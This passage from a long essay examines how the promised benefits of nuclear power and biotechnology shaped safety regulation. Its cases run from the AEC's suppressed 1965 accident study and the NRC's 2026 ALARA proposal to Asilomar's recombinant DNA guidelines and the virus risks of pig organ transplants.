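The Price-Anderson Act covered only plants licensed by August 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Representative Chet Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update WASH-740 before seeking an extension. The AEC agreed and went back to Brookhaven for the update. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, led a steering committee of agency officials.

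Some expected the new study to produce more comforting results because engineers had learned a great deal since 1957, but reactors had also grown larger. The study assumed that all the safety systems failed at a 1,000-megawatt electric plant and that there was a large hole in its containment building, the strong outer shell meant to hold in radioactivity. An early estimate put deaths at up to 45,000, thirteen times the 1957 figure, and contamination could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania. Brookhaven soon dropped casualty figures from its drafts as too uncertain and too inflammatory, and put the cost of the damage at $17 billion.

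AEC officials objected that the study left out every safety system added since 1957. The complaint was fair, because a regulator can learn little about risk from a worst case without a probability. But some objections were openly political. Stanley Szawlewicz, who worked in the division that developed reactors, warned that the coal lobby would exploit the figures and suggested studying a milder accident.

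Assuming a milder accident, in which the safety systems worked, would have caused a different problem, because so little radioactivity would escape that Congress might see no need to extend the Price-Anderson Act. The AEC needed to show that an accident could be bad enough to justify government insurance, but it did not want the public to dwell on that possibility.

Beck also commissioned an estimate of the probability from the Planning Research Corporation. Its analysts used data from 1,500 reactor-years of operation and were 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. A simple calculation gives the same limit. If the chance were 1 in 500, the probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be

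(1 − 1/500)^1,500 ≈ 5%

Experience could therefore rule out a rate much above 1 in 500, but it could not establish a far lower one. Establishing a rate of one in a million this way would take about three million reactor-years. Experts judged that the chance might be as low as one in a billion. If a reactor saves one life a year and an accident would kill 45,000 people, the highest tolerable probability is 1 in 45,000. The 1 in 500 limit was 90 times too high to meet that standard, while the experts' figure met it easily, so the case for safety depended almost entirely on their judgement.

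In January 1965 Beck discussed the drafts with a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, which urged the AEC to withhold the results. Commissioner John Palfrey disagreed. He pointed out that the AEC was treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for reactor makers and owners to bear themselves, and that hiding the study would make this look worse. In June the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that major accidents had become less likely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than WASH-740 had estimated. The AEC gave no numbers in the letter.

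Commissioner James Ramey persuaded a trade journal not to print anything about the study. David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a proposed reactor in California, asked for a copy. Palfrey, who had by then accepted his colleagues' decision, replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Pesonen accused the AEC of suppression in *The Nation* that October. The AEC stood by its answer and released its working papers only in 1973, after critics requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

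Walker points out that the letter to Congress summarised the findings accurately, if delicately, and that the study contained no important new insight for engineers. He nevertheless concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program". The missing numbers were also relevant to Congress's decision to extend Price-Anderson for ten years and keep the liability limit at $560 million. That was about 3% of the damage estimated in the unpublished draft, which members could not have worked out from the letter.

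### Bigger reactors and emergency cooling

Cheap power became a more serious promise in the 1960s. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market. Westinghouse followed, and the companies received many orders. Manufacturers argued that larger plants would produce cheaper electricity. Walker and Wellock report that by 1969 the AEC had approved construction of 28 reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less.

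Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and a larger reactor produces more of it. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that if a large reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency supply failed, the fuel could melt and break through the containment building. The AEC had treated containment as an independent last defence, but public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale.

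The AEC was building a test reactor in Idaho for this purpose, but the project was long delayed, partly because the AEC diverted money from safety research on existing reactors to developing the fast breeder. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg promoted the breeder as a source of almost unlimited energy, and this promise directly reduced the effort to measure a risk in existing reactors.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. When they injected emergency coolant, steam pressure kept it away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break that had caused the leak. The model differed from a real reactor in too many ways to prove that real emergency cooling systems would fail, but the result cast doubt on the methods engineers used to show that they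 would work. While it prepared new rules, the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the Joint Committee.

The rules the AEC issued in June 1971 capped the heat a reactor could generate and forced some utilities to run their plants at lower power. But critics, including the recently founded Union of Concerned Scientists, called the rules vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. Public hearings began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. They filled more than 22,000 pages, led to small but important changes, and showed the public how far the AEC's own experts disagreed.

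### A new agency and a new estimate

In 1974 Congress split the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and another new agency took over energy research (NRC, 2025). Critics had long compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, but President Nixon had asked for a separate regulator partly because he hoped it would license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo. The promise of energy thus helped bring about a reform that safety campaigners wanted.

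The NRC inherited a study that the AEC had commissioned in 1972 from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His final report of October 1975, known as WASH-1400, used *fault trees*, diagrams that trace a major accident back to the failures of individual parts. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 attempts, both should fail together once in 10,000 attempts if the failures are independent. But if a fire also disabled both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, they would fail together about once in 900. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama who was using a candle to look for air leaks set insulation alight, and the fire nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

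WASH-1400 replaced a single expert guess with a chain of estimates that critics could inspect. Its summary, as published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, made the bolder claim that events such as fires, dam failures and air crashes were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. A footnote explained that the comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. CCNR's *All About Meltdowns*, a campaign group's account of the study, gives its worst case as 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers. On those figures, the comparison left out more than nine-tenths of the deaths from the study's worst-case accident, whereas most victims of an air crash or a burst dam die at once.

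The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review WASH-1400. In September 1978 the group called the method a real advance but could not say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure that the study greatly understated their uncertainty. It also found that the summary described the full report poorly and made the risk look more settled than it was. In January 1979 the NRC publicly withdrew its full endorsement of the summary, its most reassuring document, a very different response from the AEC's in 1965.

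### Three Mile Island and the safety record

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on breaks in large pipes and had given little attention to small faults that operators could make worse. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected and circulated the lessons.

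The containment building held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped. Walker and Wellock report that studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. The accident weakened the industry's belief that severe core damage was almost impossible. It supported the industry's belief that several layers of protection would usually spare the public, although one accident cannot establish how often containment would hold.

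Some of the credit belongs to the AEC, which had required backup equipment and assumed bad conditions when it assessed designs. Because of earthquake hazards, it did not accept plans for reactors at Bodega Head and Malibu in California. It also adopted an informal rule against building in the middle of cities after a utility proposed a reactor in New York. Public protest helped to stop the New York and Bodega projects too. Utilities did not find the AEC compliant. One executive compared its licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition, and the average review of a construction permit lengthened from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970.

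### Where optimism became suppression

Most of the AEC's errors came from ordinary optimism about a new technology. Strauss's prediction, the commissioners' trust that research would solve a breeder's problems, and the belief that large reactors would behave like small ones were all open to challenge by anyone who knew of them. But the AEC also suppressed unwelcome evidence when it withheld the safety panel's report in 1956, denied in 1965 that the accident study existed, and kept the cooling tests from its own overseers in 1971. In all three cases, concern for the nuclear programme influenced what officials disclosed.

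In these episodes, the AEC failed the check on publication but did better on new evidence. Its private estimates of the damage rose as reactors grew, and officials who disliked the figures did not replace them with lower ones. The promise of nuclear power affected who learned about the risk more than it affected what the AEC's experts believed. The AEC's record on independence was mixed. Brookhaven and the outside safety panel gave unwelcome answers, but the AEC decided what to do with them, and it showed the 1965 drafts to the industry but withheld them from the public.

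The AEC gave up one of the best arguments for accepting some nuclear risk, the air pollution from coal plants, to avoid awkward questions about accidents. The coal lobby had been attacking nuclear subsidies, and nuclear supporters had replied by pointing to air pollution. Chauncey Starr, who later tried to infer acceptable risk from public records, claimed that a nuclear plant might be 150,000 times safer than the routine operation of a fossil-fuel plant. In the spring of 1965, according to Walker, the two sides reached an unwritten understanding that the AEC would stop attacking coal plants over air pollution and the coal lobby would stop attacking reactors over safety.

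People who lived near reactors gained the right to public hearings in 1957 and received some of the electricity. But the AEC would not disclose the size of the risk, so they could not make an informed choice about it. The liability cap also meant that after a disaster they would depend on Congress for compensation above the cap.

### Japan before Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. Its main safety regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

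The commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power. The regulator knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not specifically instruct it to. This is a clearer failure to act on new evidence than any in the AEC's record, because the warning concerned a particular plant, the remedy was feasible, and there were five years in which to act.

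Cheap electricity played only an indirect part in the motives the commission described. TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt its plants' operation and weaken its position in lawsuits. The regulators had assured the public that existing plants were safe, and demanding improvements would have suggested otherwise. Japan already depended on the electricity by then, so officials were protecting an existing benefit rather than a promised one, as well as their own past assurances. The government moved nuclear regulation out of the economy ministry in September 2012, 38 years after Congress split the AEC.

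## Has nuclear regulation since become too cautious?

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's regulator left a plant exposed to a known tsunami risk. Afterwards, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors, and power companies burned more imported gas, oil and coal. Electricity prices and air pollution rose, and a regulator who counted only the deaths a reactor might cause would have missed both. Critics say nuclear agencies have overlooked such harms for decades, because the public blames them for reactor accidents but not for pollution from the coal plants that run instead.

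### Deaths per unit of electricity

*What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (Ritchie, 2020) calculates each source's deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity produced. One terawatt-hour is about what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
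| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, but researchers disagree about how many people Chernobyl will eventually kill. High projections reach about 60,000 cancer deaths. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so that toll would add 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour to the nuclear rate. Even then, nuclear power would be about forty times safer than coal and four times safer than gas.

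This comparison supports keeping a reactor open if coal would replace it. It is a weaker argument for building a new reactor, which may compete with wind or solar power, or with a coal plant that has better filters than the plants used to calculate the 24.6 figure. Past averages also cannot rule out an accident worse than any so far, and they leave out harms other than death. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes around Fukushima.

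### What two shutdowns cost

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated how many people died because Japan's electricity became more expensive. Prices rose by up to 38% in some regions and much less in others, depending partly on how much nuclear power each had used. Comparing these regions, the economists found that higher prices led people to use less electricity and that more people died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. They estimated at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, or about 4,600 nationwide if the rest of the country was affected equally.

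The paper compares its figure with the accident's toll, which it gives as no confirmed radiation deaths at that point, a projected 130 in the long run, and 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. But closing other reactors could not have prevented any of those deaths, so the figure should be compared with the toll of future accidents that the closures might have prevented. Suppose Japan idled 50 reactors for three years, or 150 reactor-years, and 4,600 people died as a result, about 31 per reactor-year. If an accident would have killed 45,000 people, the early estimate in the Atomic Energy Commission's unpublished study, the closures saved lives on balance only if each reactor's yearly chance of such an accident was above about 1 in 1,500. Few experts would put the chance of such a deadly accident that high, though Japan had just learned that its regulators' assurances were unreliable.

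The cause of the extra deaths is also uncertain. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that the government's campaigns to save electricity after the shutdowns increased deaths, mainly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Appeals to save power had more effect than prices. Both studies suggest that losing the reactors led to deaths, but the government could have prevented some of them by subsidising heating or telling elderly people to keep cool.

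Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity in 2011. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly power-plant data to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version of the paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost society $12 billion a year. The published version gives a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that still came from air pollution, and the total was still more than they thought avoiding accident risk and nuclear waste could be worth.

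Researchers estimated those deaths by multiplying small increases in pollution across a large population by a risk per unit of exposure. Critics of radiation rules reject this kind of calculation, but the evidence is stronger for soot than for low-dose radiation, because researchers have measured soot's effects at the levels people ordinarily breathe. Another objection is that the model holds renewable energy constant. If the phase-out helped win support for wind and solar power, some of the extra coal burning would have been temporary.

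In both countries, the main decision, to stop using working reactors, was largely political. The studies are good evidence that such a decision can cause more deaths than it prevents. They don't show that the everyday rules on reactor design and radiation are too strict, because that depends on what the rules cost.

### How much of the expense comes from regulation?

In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for the small number of new reactors. According to the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Of the few that the NRC has authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. The order says the agency guards against remote risks without regard for the cost of doing so. But utilities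 also cancelled many reactors in the 1970s and 1980s because electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and interest rates were high.

Construction records suggest several causes for rising costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the costs of American plants over five decades. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. These figures can't fully separate the effects of regulation from those of management, because some of the supervision exists to satisfy the regulator.

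The two recent reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of about $14 billion, and finished seven years late. Regulation and problems in the industry both contributed. A new NRC rule on aircraft impacts had forced a redesign of the building around the reactor. But much of the delay after the NRC licensed construction in 2012 came from incomplete designs, poorly made components and the bankruptcy of the manufacturer, Westinghouse.

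Any delay also adds interest. If a utility spends $10 billion evenly over five years and pays 8% a year, interest adds about $2 billion. If it spreads the same spending over ten years, interest adds about $5 billion. When a regulator demands a change halfway through construction, the delay can therefore cost the utility far more than the new equipment. A contractor's mistake, such as pouring concrete in the wrong place, can cause similarly expensive delays. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that costs fell in South Korea while they rose steeply in the United States, so rising costs are not inevitable. Regulation clearly contributed to the American increase, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause.

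### ALARA and the linear no-threshold model

The order singled out two principles of radiation protection. The *linear no-threshold model* (LNT) assumes that any dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. *ALARA*, the rule that doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", follows from LNT because if no dose is free of risk, staying below the legal limit may not be enough. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that ALARA also requires operators to keep trying to reduce doses that are already legal.

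The NRC measures radiation dose in rem, and Americans receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. The NRC uses a coefficient under which each rem adds a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying from cancer. At that rate, a radiation worker who receives the yearly limit of 5 rem has an added risk of 1 in 400. The yearly limit for a member of the public is 0.1 rem, and a person who received that much every year for 70 years would have an added risk of 1 in 286.

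Such small effects are hard to check because about 20% of Americans die from cancer anyway. If 10,000 people each received one rem, the model predicts 5 extra deaths on top of an expected 2,000, but chance alone would typically change that 2,000 by about 40. Researchers would need to follow about 2.5 million people for the predicted excess to be twice the chance variation. They would also have to allow for smoking, diet and other causes of cancer.

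Regulators therefore extrapolate from higher doses, such as those received by survivors of the atomic bombs. When the NRC adopted the model for its 1991 rules, it called this a policy choice in the absence of convincing evidence for a threshold. Cells can repair damaged DNA, so the risk at low doses may be lower than a linear model predicts. But Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that two large continuing studies of radiation workers have so far supported a linear link between cumulative dose and some cancers, even at low doses.

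The executive order argues that the models "lack sound scientific basis" and lead to absurd results, such as protecting people from less radiation than they receive naturally. The comparison with natural exposure helps show that the added risk is small, but not that it is zero, because the models imply that background radiation causes cancer too. A better objection to ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") is that "reasonably" has no clear limit. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes this as the industry's main complaint, because companies have had to meet demands that the safety case did not justify.

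### A new mission for the NRC

Congress had already responded to the argument that the NRC undercounted benefits. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the agency to add to its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In the old statement, the agency promised "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". In the new one, adopted in January 2025, the NRC (2025) still begins with protecting the public, but says it does so by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment of civilian nuclear energy technologies".

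The NRC's lawyers thought the Act changed less than this wording might suggest. In *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act*, Ezell, Gamin and colleagues (2024) noted that Congress dropped a phrase from an early draft of the provision that would have added improving "the general welfare" to the agency's mission. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, had wanted the NRC to consider the harm from a fossil-fuel plant that might run in place of a reactor it refused. The lawyers concluded that Congress had not authorised the NRC to weigh such wider costs and benefits in its safety findings, and that the agency must not return to promoting the industry it regulates, as its predecessor had.

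Seven months after the lawyers gave that opinion, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security alongside safety. It set a goal of expanding nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. It also directed the agency to cut staff, decide on new reactors within 18 months, and reduce its outside safety panel to the legal minimum. Congress had strengthened that panel's independence in 1957 after the dispute over the Detroit breeder reactor.

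Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in 2024 that the new mission would lead the NRC to enforce only the bare minimum of safety. He warned in 2025 that the order would destroy the agency's independence and make a serious accident more likely. He gave no probability, and his prediction will be hard to test for many years. His concern applies more to reactor accidents than to small radiation doses, because a missed design fault could do far more harm.

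In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule that narrows its panel's work to focus on new designs and other important safety questions, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. The panel's chairman supported the change. The change could improve safety if experts had been spending time on routine matters, but someone must now decide in advance which matters are routine, and regulators treated small leaks as routine before Three Mile Island.

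### What the radiation proposal would change

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its regulations. The proposal would keep the 5-rem and 0.1-rem limits and replace ALARA with a "graded approach", which requires stronger precautions as expected doses rise. As under existing rules, workers would need training if their expected dose exceeds 0.1 rem a year and individual monitoring if it exceeds 0.5 rem.

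Below the limits, a company could use a cost test to decide whether more protection was reasonable. Under its guidance, the NRC would accept $5,200, in 2014 dollars, as the value of avoiding one *person-rem*, meaning one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. Suppose shielding would spare each of 20 workers 0.2 rem, or 4 person-rem in all. That benefit would be worth $20,800, so the company would have a reason to install the shielding at $15,000 but not at $50,000. At a 1-in-2,000 risk of death per rem, $5,200 per person-rem works out to about $10 million per death prevented, close to the usual American figure for a statistical life.

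The proposal would also loosen several rules:

- The target for doses from radioactive releases would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year, and a plant could justify a higher target on grounds of cost if it stayed below the public limit.
- Workers could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed within it.
- Companies could apply for higher public limits in particular cases.

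For someone exposed at the target level for 70 years, the change in the first rule would raise the estimated risk of fatal cancer from about 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 1,100. Actual doses are usually much lower. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the agency was removing ambiguity without lowering the bar on safety. He is right that the basic limits stay the same, but ALARA exists to keep doses below those limits, so doses could still rise.

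Companies could keep their present radiation programmes, and the NRC expects little change at existing large reactors. The Energy Department, whose facilities have separate rules, went further. It dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The NRC took public comments on its proposal until 31 August. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the first major reactor rule completed under the order came in October and concerned the use of government test data in licence applications. The ALARA change was therefore still pending in late October. The order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for final rules, and a final version may differ from the July text.

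### New evidence, or more weight on benefits?

The NRC did not adopt the president's view of the science. It found "insufficient evidence to refute" the linear no-threshold model and no suitable replacement. It also rejected a system based only on fixed limits, which would need a threshold below which radiation does not cause cancer. The proposal cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. The limit for workers is 5 rem a year, so that conclusion is hard to reconcile with a press release in which the NRC (2026) describes its dose limits as well below levels associated with known health effects.

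In three 2015 petitions, petitioners had already asked the agency to abandon the model and ALARA, arguing in part that low doses might be beneficial. It refused in 2021, explaining that ALARA required only reasonable measures and not the lowest possible dose. In 2026 it wrote that this description was still correct but that companies and inspectors had not applied it that way. Its evidence was about company spending rather than the biological effects of radiation. Companies differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a dose, and they generally spend much more than the NRC's own standard. This supports the charge of excessive caution, although companies may also have their own reasons to protect workers, such as avoiding lawsuits.

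The proposal thus mainly changes how much risk the NRC will tolerate and keeps its basic risk estimate. It comes close to lowering that estimate in one place, where it supports higher releases by asserting that cells' responses would reduce the harm from low doses. Nuclear News points out that the NRC cites no source for this claim. Amir Bahadori, a radiation-safety specialist at Kansas State University, told the magazine that the proposal generally fits current science but omits important studies that support the model.

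A larger benefit can justify tolerating more risk. In its proposal, the NRC cites international competition in artificial intelligence, whose data centres use a great deal of electricity, as a reason for urgent action. It also suggests that excessive caution may do more harm than low doses of radiation by discouraging nuclear power. But it does not estimate how many more reactors would be built under the new rule, or what they would replace. The health benefits could easily exceed the harm from slightly higher doses if the reactors replaced coal plants. If they only supplied new data centres, the benefit would be whatever those centres produced, and people near the reactors might see little of it.

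The benefits the NRC does measure are small. It expects the rule to save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. If each person-rem is valued at $5,200, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year across the country would cancel that saving and cause about one expected death from cancer. Bahadori doubts the savings would last, because workers who received higher doses, or believed they faced more risk, might demand more pay.

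Nicole Martinez, a radiation-safety specialist at Clemson University, supports the graded approach but told Nuclear News that she would start individual monitoring at 0.1 rem. She also questions how the NRC can allow higher yearly doses without tracking a worker's lifetime total, and worries that employers might reward people for accepting more radiation. The NRC could meet these objections at lower cost than by keeping ALARA as it is. It could adopt the cost test, which gives "reasonable" a definite meaning, and decide the monitoring threshold and release targets separately.

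## Did the promise of new medicines loosen limits on biotechnology?

In Charles Jones's model, a technology that lengthens lives can justify several times the risk of one that only makes people richer. Biologists have often promised longer lives when asking for permission to do risky work, with varying results. American officials relaxed the rules on joining genes from different organisms within three years of writing them. Trials of pig kidneys in people began only after nearly three decades of argument about pig viruses, and scientists who had hoped to build mirror-image bacteria concluded that nobody should build them.

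### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that a strain carrying a toxin gene or tumour-virus DNA might escape and infect people. In 1973 participants at a scientific conference warned the National Academy of Sciences that the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", according to Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*.

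A year later, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers to postpone two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other used DNA from animal viruses. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and stood to lose from a pause.

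*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes a meeting that the same circle of scientists organised at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975. Participants agreed to resume most experiments with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and to keep postponing the most worrying ones. They already expected benefits. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* said that the technique had no practical application yet, but predicted "significant practical utility".

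Nobody had much evidence about the benefits or hazards of recombinant DNA research. Donald Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled that the analysis of both was "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". As director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), he issued federal guidelines in June 1976 that banned some experiments, set four levels of laboratory containment for the rest, and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. The guidelines applied only to federally funded research. Members of Congress proposed more than a dozen bills to cover private companies as well, but none passed.

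The limits may have loosened either because scientists learned that the risk was lower than they had feared, or because people hoped for medical and commercial benefits. The order of events helps distinguish between these explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1976 | Boyer and an investor found Genentech to make drugs with recombinant DNA |
| June 1976 | NIH issues its guidelines |
| May 1977 | Californian researchers announce that they have copied the rat insulin gene in bacteria |
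| June 1977 | Experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, agree that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic germ |
| September 1977 | NIH first proposes looser rules, and Senator Edward Kennedy abandons his own bill |
| January 1978 | Virus experts meeting at Ascot, England, judge that copying viral DNA in the weakened bacteria is no riskier than handling the virus |
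| September 1978 | Genentech and the City of Hope hospital announce bacteria that make human insulin |
| December 1978 | NIH issues looser guidelines |
| March 1979 | NIH scientists publish tests in mice of bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA |
| January 1980 | NIH relaxes the guidelines again |

The Falmouth meeting took place before NIH proposed relaxing any rules, which supports the first explanation. But the most direct experiment came too late to justify the December 1978 rules. Its results were mostly reassuring, because the bacteria spread infection far less readily than the virus did. Some preparations of the joined DNA did infect mice, however.

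Commercial hopes preceded both the expert meetings and the strict rules. Since scientists who expected great practical benefits agreed to those rules, the expectation alone cannot explain why NIH later relaxed them. Insulin also didn't have to wait for looser rules. Genentech's partners succeeded while the 1976 guidelines were still in force by building the gene chemically, which the guidelines treated as less dangerous than taking it from human cells.

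Susan Wright (2016) puts more weight on politics in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* and in a longer book, *Molecular Politics*, which trace how American and British controls rose and fell. In her account, the experts at Falmouth answered a narrow question, whether a feeble laboratory strain could start an epidemic, and biologists then presented the answer to Congress as general evidence of safety. Some participants were still concerned about other hazards, such as a bacterium that made a hormone in a laboratory worker's gut. A summary of the meeting circulated within weeks, but the full proceedings appeared only in May 1978, after Kennedy had given up his bill.

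Kennedy himself cited an experiment by Cohen suggesting that bacteria could join foreign DNA without human help. Critics replied that an effect obtained under special laboratory conditions was weak evidence of what happens in nature. People who wanted to avoid regulation brought the evidence to Congress, and Wright correctly includes their role in the explanation, though it does not make the evidence false.

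A comparison with Britain does not settle the question. Britain put trade-union representatives of laboratory workers on its advisory group, and its policy differed from the American one until 1978. It then relaxed its rules too. British officials had the same new evidence as the Americans and the same worries about foreign competition, so either could explain the change.

The decision does fairly well on the second of the five checks, because new evidence supported at least the first relaxation for the standard strain. It does worse on the first, because most of the people who judged the risk used the technique, and Boyer had founded a company based on it. The infectious disease specialists at Falmouth had less at stake, however. Publication was slow when it mattered to Congress.

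*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) cites the historian Luis Campos, who describes Asilomar as "incredibly messy and human". Technical discussion dominated, and participants hardly considered who would be affected. They began to write guidelines only after lawyers raised liability. Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave the public more say. In 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and a panel of ordinary citizens spent months questioning scientists before recommending that the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

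Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so insulin from engineered bacteria promised a more secure supply and fewer allergic reactions rather than a treatment where none existed. Critics of the research also saw its appeal. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), published in a radical science magazine, described "remarkable applications and grim hazards". Growth hormone turned out to be the strongest example of a benefit, though few people were discussing it at the time. Until 1985, when hormone from engineered bacteria replaced it, doctors treated some children with growth hormone from human corpses, which infected a number of them with a fatal brain disease.

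The controls probably delayed research by two or three years at most. If they delayed safer hormones by that long, some patients may have died as a result, though nobody at Asilomar could have known that.

### Organs from pigs

More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, most of them for a kidney. Surgeons have long hoped to use organs from animals, which is called *xenotransplantation*. The patient receives nearly all of the benefit, but people who never agreed to the operation share the risk. Doctors weaken the patient's immune system for the transplant, so a virus from the animal organ could adapt to humans in the patient's body and spread to others.

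In 1997 Clive Patience, Yasuhiro Takeuchi and Robin Weiss reported in *Nature Medicine* that a virus from pig cells could infect human cells in a dish. The virus is a retrovirus, like HIV, and its genes are part of the pig's DNA. Farmers can rid a herd of ordinary infections by raising the animals in clean conditions, but piglets inherit this one. That October the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended trials of pig tissue until researchers could test patients for the virus.

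In 1998, the transplant researcher Fritz Bach and eight colleagues called for a moratorium in the same journal. They were concerned about consent as much as virology, arguing that a dying patient may reasonably accept almost any risk but cannot accept it for everyone else. They therefore wanted a public debate before surgeons went further.

Suppose a pig kidney gives a patient five more years of life, and an epidemic started by a transplant would kill a million people with forty years left each. The epidemic would take 40 million years of life, so the benefit justifies a transplant only if its chance of starting the epidemic is at most 1 in 8 million. The patient, who counts only the risk to himself, would accept a much higher chance.

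The FDA let trials resume once tests were available rather than adopt a general moratorium. But in 1999 it effectively ruled out organs from apes and monkeys, whose viruses are more likely to infect people. Regulators kept most of the hoped-for benefit while rejecting the more dangerous source. The same year, researchers tested 160 people who had been exposed to living pig tissue and found no infection with the retrovirus.

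That was good news, but 160 patients are too few to establish that a risk is very small. If one patient in 54 caught the virus, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no infections among 160. To meet the 1-in-8-million limit at that rate, the chance of an infection growing into the million-death epidemic would have to be below about 1 in 150,000. As with reactors in the 1960s, the case for safety had to rest mainly on an understanding of the mechanism.

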